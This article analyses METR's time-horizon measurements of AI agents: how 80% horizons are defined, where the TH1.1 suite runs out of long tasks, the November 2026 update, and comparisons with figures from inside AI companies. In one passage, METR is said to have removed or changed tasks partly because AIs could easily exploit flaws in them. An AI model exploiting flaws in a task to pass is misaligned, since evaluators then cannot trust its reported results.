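Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, which led to a separate dispute over what those horizons measure. Suppose an AI has a 98% chance of completing an easy one-hour task, an 80% chance for a typical one and a 25% chance for a hard one. If the three kinds are equally common, its chance of completing a random one-hour task is 68%. One hour is its 80% horizon for typical tasks, but its 80% horizon for random tasks is shorter. The two definitions agree at 50%, because easy tasks then raise the average success rate as much as hard tasks lower it.

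Moss argued that the random task is what matters in practice, and Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon the same way. Moss thought METR was calculating the typical version. Kwa replied that METR's curve is closer to the random version because it is fitted to every attempt on every task, easy or hard. Moss conceded that the original description was wrong, but still doubted that METR's figure corresponds to either definition.

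The estimates still differ widely. For what Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, Moss's fit gave an 80% horizon of around 110 minutes on typical tasks and five minutes on random ones, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Barry's fit also used the random definition, but its values were about twice METR's, and most were within METR's margins of error. In METR's later note on modelling choices, Barry suggested raising the 80% horizons by only about 20%, and could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%. A tenfold overstatement therefore looks unlikely.

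Even Moss's version mostly shifts the forecasts without changing their shape. With a linear fit, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones. With a quadratic fit, it reaches one month in February 2028 and January 2029, respectively.

### The forecasts against later measurements

The last AI in Moss's main fit was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. METR has since measured several newer AIs on the same TH1.1 suite, including two released in February 2026. The reconstructed curves are at 5.0 and 5.4 hours for that month. GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 5.8 hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours.

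Both are above the curves, but this is weak evidence for acceleration. Moss's trend describes the average AI for its date, so the best AIs should be above it. The two curves also differ by less than 10% in February, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate for Opus 4.6. The result was more surprising relative to forecasts based on the long-run growth rate. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 had a 20th percentile of 15 hours, and by March Cotra considered it much too conservative.

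TH1.1 no longer works well by the time steady and accelerating growth differ enough to test. The reconstructed curves differ by about a factor of two in December 2026, at 25 and 49 hours, but METR has considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable since May. It added that warning along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Barry describes as notably less capable than the version Anthropic announced in April. Even a precise estimate for the early version would therefore have been a poor test of the forecast for that date.

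Kinniment and colleagues reported longer tasks in November 2026, but adding a point from those tasks to Moss's chart would not be enough to settle whether growth is steady or accelerating. When METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1, GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55%, or 0.6 doublings, even though the AI had not changed. A similar shift would equal almost two-thirds of the gap between the steady and accelerating curves in December 2026. A fair comparison would require testing the same AIs on both suites, then fitting all the tasks on one scale of difficulty.

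Evidence from other benchmarks favours acceleration more clearly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic from the same month. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had also roughly doubled in speed. Constant growth would give a ratio of 1 and the reconstructed quadratic gives about 1.25, so METR's estimate implies sharper acceleration than the quadratic does. But the estimate covers one developer and uses a different measure of ability, and a doubled rate over about a year fits a second kink as well as a smooth curve.

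## How the estimates behave when AIs reach the longest tasks

Steady and accelerating growth give clearly different forecasts only for time horizons of a day or more, which is about where METR's TH1.1 suite runs out of tasks. Its longest task takes a person 30 hours. To estimate well the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the AI mostly passes and some longer ones that it mostly fails. As AIs improve, fewer tasks remain that they mostly fail, so the estimate depends more on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

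With the shared slope parameter of 0.84 from Barry's refits, an AI with a time horizon of one hour should pass about 5% of its attempts at 30-hour tasks. An AI with a horizon of 12 hours should pass 32%, and one with a horizon of 40 hours should pass 56%. The suite contains no task that the AI with the 40-hour horizon should fail more than half the time, so METR would have to extrapolate its 50% point.

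A simplified calculation shows how quickly the information runs out. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Suppose that they all take 16 hours and that the slope is again 0.84:

| True time horizon | Expected number solved out of 31 |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 12.5 |
| 20 hours | 17 |
| 40 hours | 21 |
| 80 hours | 25 |
| 160 hours | 27 |
| 320 hours | 29 |

Doubling the time horizon from 10 hours to 20 adds more than four solved tasks, but doubling it from 160 to 320 adds fewer than two. If an AI either always or never solves each task, chance in which tasks METR included would typically change the count by about two at 160 hours, more than the doubling does. Faulty tasks also matter more at long horizons. If errors made four of the 31 tasks impossible, a perfect AI would solve 27 and appear to have a time horizon of about 160 hours.

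### The larger suite of January 2026

METR built TH1.1 partly to raise this ceiling. It added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and changed 53 of the rest, so only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite were the same as before. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. METR usually removed or changed a task because its description was confusing, AIs could easily exploit a flaw in it, or its scoring had errors.

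In METR's old task suite, six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more had a human baseline. In the new suite, only five of 31 did, so METR added longer tasks by relying more on experts' estimates of how long they take.

METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 AIs from TH1.0 and published old and new figures side by side for seven of them. Six of the new estimates fell within the old 95% intervals. The seventh, for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old lower limit of 4.0. The agreement for the other six is reassuring but was fairly likely, because the two suites share so many tasks.

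Switching to the Inspect testing software affected the estimates less than the new tasks did. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks in METR's own software, 270 on the same tasks in Inspect, and 320 on the new tasks in Inspect. For o3, the figures were 94, 78 and 119 minutes. METR also compared each task's average scores in the two software systems and found a statistically significant difference for only three.

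The new tasks made the estimates of the strongest AIs more precise, but not for long. In the table below, the last two columns give the distance from the estimate to each end of its 95% interval, as a factor. The first four rows are METR's January figures, and the last uses Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February:

| AI | TH1.1 time horizon | Factor down to the lower end | Factor up to the upper end |
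|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The lower margin hardly changes from one AI to the next, but the upper margin triples between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, as expected if the suite has plenty of tasks that strong AIs pass and too few that they fail.

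### Claude Opus 4.6

METR first published a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, on 20 February 2026. On 3 March it corrected the regularization mistake, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The correction of about 2.5 hours is small compared with the interval, but it is half the time horizon that METR had estimated for Opus 4.5.

The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task. As with Opus 4.5, it comes from redraws that leave out most of the AI's failures. Opus 4.6 never solved five of the 19 software engineering tasks with estimated times above eight hours. If METR redrew only those 19 tasks, ignoring task families, about 2.4% of the redraws would include at most one unsolved task, counting repeats. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of redraws exceed, so the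 66-hour figure reflects datasets in which Opus 4.6 can do nearly every task at least some of the time.

The evidence that Opus 4.6 can do longer tasks than its predecessors is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value of its time horizon. But the lower end of its interval is about equal to METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5, so the data do not show how large the improvement was.

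### The last AIs measured on TH1.1

METR released TH1.1 in late January, and a month later METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already called for "yet longer tasks". METR nevertheless added GPT-5.4 to its results page on 10 April, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. It added its warning about measurements above 16 hours the same day as Claude Mythos Preview.

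Sixteen hours is a little less than one doubling below the longest task. If the shared slope is right, an AI with that time horizon should still fail more than 60% of its attempts at 30-hour tasks, which gives METR some failures to base an estimate on. Above 16 hours, the range of usable task lengths shrinks quickly. An estimate of 20 or 30 hours on TH1.1 therefore suggests that the AI is beyond the suite's reliable range. Using that estimate as a point in a regression would be a mistake, because in the simplified calculation two AIs with time horizons of 20 and 40 hours would differ by only about four solved tasks.

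If an analyst drops every AI with a time horizon above 16 hours, the trend data end in early 2026. If the analyst keeps them, the newest points have the largest errors and strongly influence the estimate of recent growth.

### Whether week-long tasks are a continuation of hour-long ones

Cotra expected METR's evaluators to struggle to write new, longer software tasks that were similar enough to the old ones, and also doubted whether the time horizon would still be meaningful for tasks that long.

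The argument is about how easily people can divide up a piece of work. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour, and several people could hardly share the work because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game takes about a day. It has separate parts, but they keep affecting one another, so one person would probably finish it fastest. On a month-long project, people may benefit from writing a design document, splitting the work into tickets and working on the pieces in parallel. Cotra thinks that few year-long tasks are as hard to divide as debugging the failing test, though a mathematician's work on one hard conjecture may be an exception.

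If a month-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, it should be easier than its length suggests. Cotra writes that, in the extreme case, AIs that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some AIs managing and others doing the individual tasks.

Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might take two months.

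If long tasks are easier to divide, difficulty may rise more slowly with task length beyond 30 hours. A chart extended to tasks of several weeks could then show an acceleration caused by the structure of long projects.

One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A 1,000-hour project that a team could finish in 150 hours would then count as 150 hours. This would reduce the problem, though timing teams would cost far more than timing individuals.

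Time horizon estimates also depend on how precisely tasks are specified. By March, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra thought that agents already had time horizons of more than 100 hours on such extremely well-specified work, compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. If a new suite specifies its long tasks more or less precisely than the old one did, the estimates will shift for that reason alone.

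### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's response to the ceiling. The researchers extended the suite with much longer tasks, judging by estimates of how much time people would need, and also tried AIs on open-ended work related to AI research.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, longer than anything in TH1.1. In January, Cotra gave only a 20% chance that time horizons would exceed that level by the end of 2026. In March, Cotra raised the end-of-year forecast to more than 100 hours, which the 40-hour estimate in November doesn't rule out.

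A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth per year. It is between TH1.1's estimates of 4.3 months for AIs released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. The 3.6-month estimate is good evidence that fast growth continued through 2026, but poor evidence that it sped up again.

The update also includes robustness checks, an appendix of time horizon diagnostics, and an ability index called MCI. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended in October reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. An ability index is also useful at these lengths because it can rank AIs by which tasks they solve, even if no one knows whether a task takes a person 40 hours or 80.

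The AIs' results on the open-ended tasks were less impressive. In one task, AIs designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR employees considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, AIs scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR rated the evaluations designed by newer AIs such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", and those from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". An evaluation can apparently be borderline acceptable even if METR's staff would not want to use it.

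Ratings like these cannot produce a doubling time, because they rank the AIs without measuring the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above". They also depend on who is scoring. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. The 3.6-month figure therefore applies mainly to work that a program can check, which is also the work developers can most easily train AIs on.

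### How far the longer tasks are an independent test

The new tasks partly answer shash42's objection, made about just 14 tasks, that METR had too few long ones. They also tested the trend, since AIs that were good at day-long tasks might have stalled on longer ones, perhaps because they lost track of earlier decisions. The estimates would then have stayed near a day however many long tasks METR added. An estimate of a working week is evidence against such a stall.

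Comparing the old and new estimates is a much weaker test, because almost any plausible result for GPT-6 Astra would have been compatible with the old estimates. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a time horizon of 12 hours in early February grows to 40 hours by about mid-August, which seems to fit the new result. But the February time horizon could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. Reaching 40 hours would take almost three doublings from the lower end and a decrease from the upper end.

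The human times are the biggest reason for caution, because METR cannot easily collect baselines for tasks this long. METR paid its earlier baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, so one 40-hour attempt would cost $2,000 to $4,000 before bonuses. People often succeeded less than half the time on the long tasks in the first suite. At that success rate, three successes would take more than six attempts. If failed attempts ran as long as successful ones, each task would cost more than $12,000 at the lowest hourly pay and more than $24,000 at the highest. Twenty such tasks would cost more than METR had spent on all its baselines by the time of the first paper.

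If METR relies on estimates instead, an error that affects only the longest tasks could greatly change the recent growth rate. Suppose the tasks listed at 40 hours really take 20, and the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is correct. The rise between the two AIs would then be 0.7 doublings instead of 1.7. Over the same six months or so, the doubling time would be about 8.5 months instead of 3.6.

That example is deliberately harsh, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 also relies on tasks without baselines, and an error common to both AIs would cancel out. Experts could also underestimate how long a task takes, if they forget how much time people lose to interruptions and dead ends on a long project.

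ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, and this possible bias is most worrying for the longest tasks. Few people are willing and able to finish a week-long task as a baseliner, and those who do are probably not typical.

### Comparisons with work inside AI companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published the day after the update, makes the sharpest criticism since then of what the time horizons imply about real work. It compares METR-style extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AIs do tasks that come up inside those companies. The comparison uses time horizons at 80% success predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than METR's new measurements.

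For the same AIs, the predicted 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the companies' figures with the 26.7 hours predicted for the best AI available on 1 September. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare predicted and internal figures for the same AI.

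Naam lists three replies from critics, one of which is that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If, for illustration, 15% of the tasks were impossible for any AI because of missing access or a mistaken request, an AI would have to pass 94% of the others to reach an 80% success rate overall. With a slope of 0.84, the task length at which it could do that would be less than a fifth of its 80% horizon on possible tasks. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of a 33-fold gap.

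The gap is smaller at 50% success but still large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), one of Naam's sources, reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is nearly 20 times as long. If OpenAI's times are those of its own researchers, their familiarity with the work could explain much of the difference, since METR's engineers were many times as fast as outsiders on METR's own codebase. The rest is probably because OpenAI's tasks are messier and their goals aren't fully written down.

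Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told *MIT Technology Review* it was no surprise that AIs fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work is needed.

Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the charts suggest, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. The 50% figures suggest faster growth. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, increasing the odds of success 2.9-fold. With a slope of 0.84, that implies 1.8 doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one every 3.9 months, which is close to METR's rate.

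Naam's evidence is therefore a strong reason not to read METR's time horizons as the length of job an AI can do inside a company, but a weaker reason to doubt the growth rate. Neither internal trend is very reliable, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. The success rates would understate progress if researchers assigned harder work as the AIs improved, or overstate it if they learned not to assign tasks that agents do badly.
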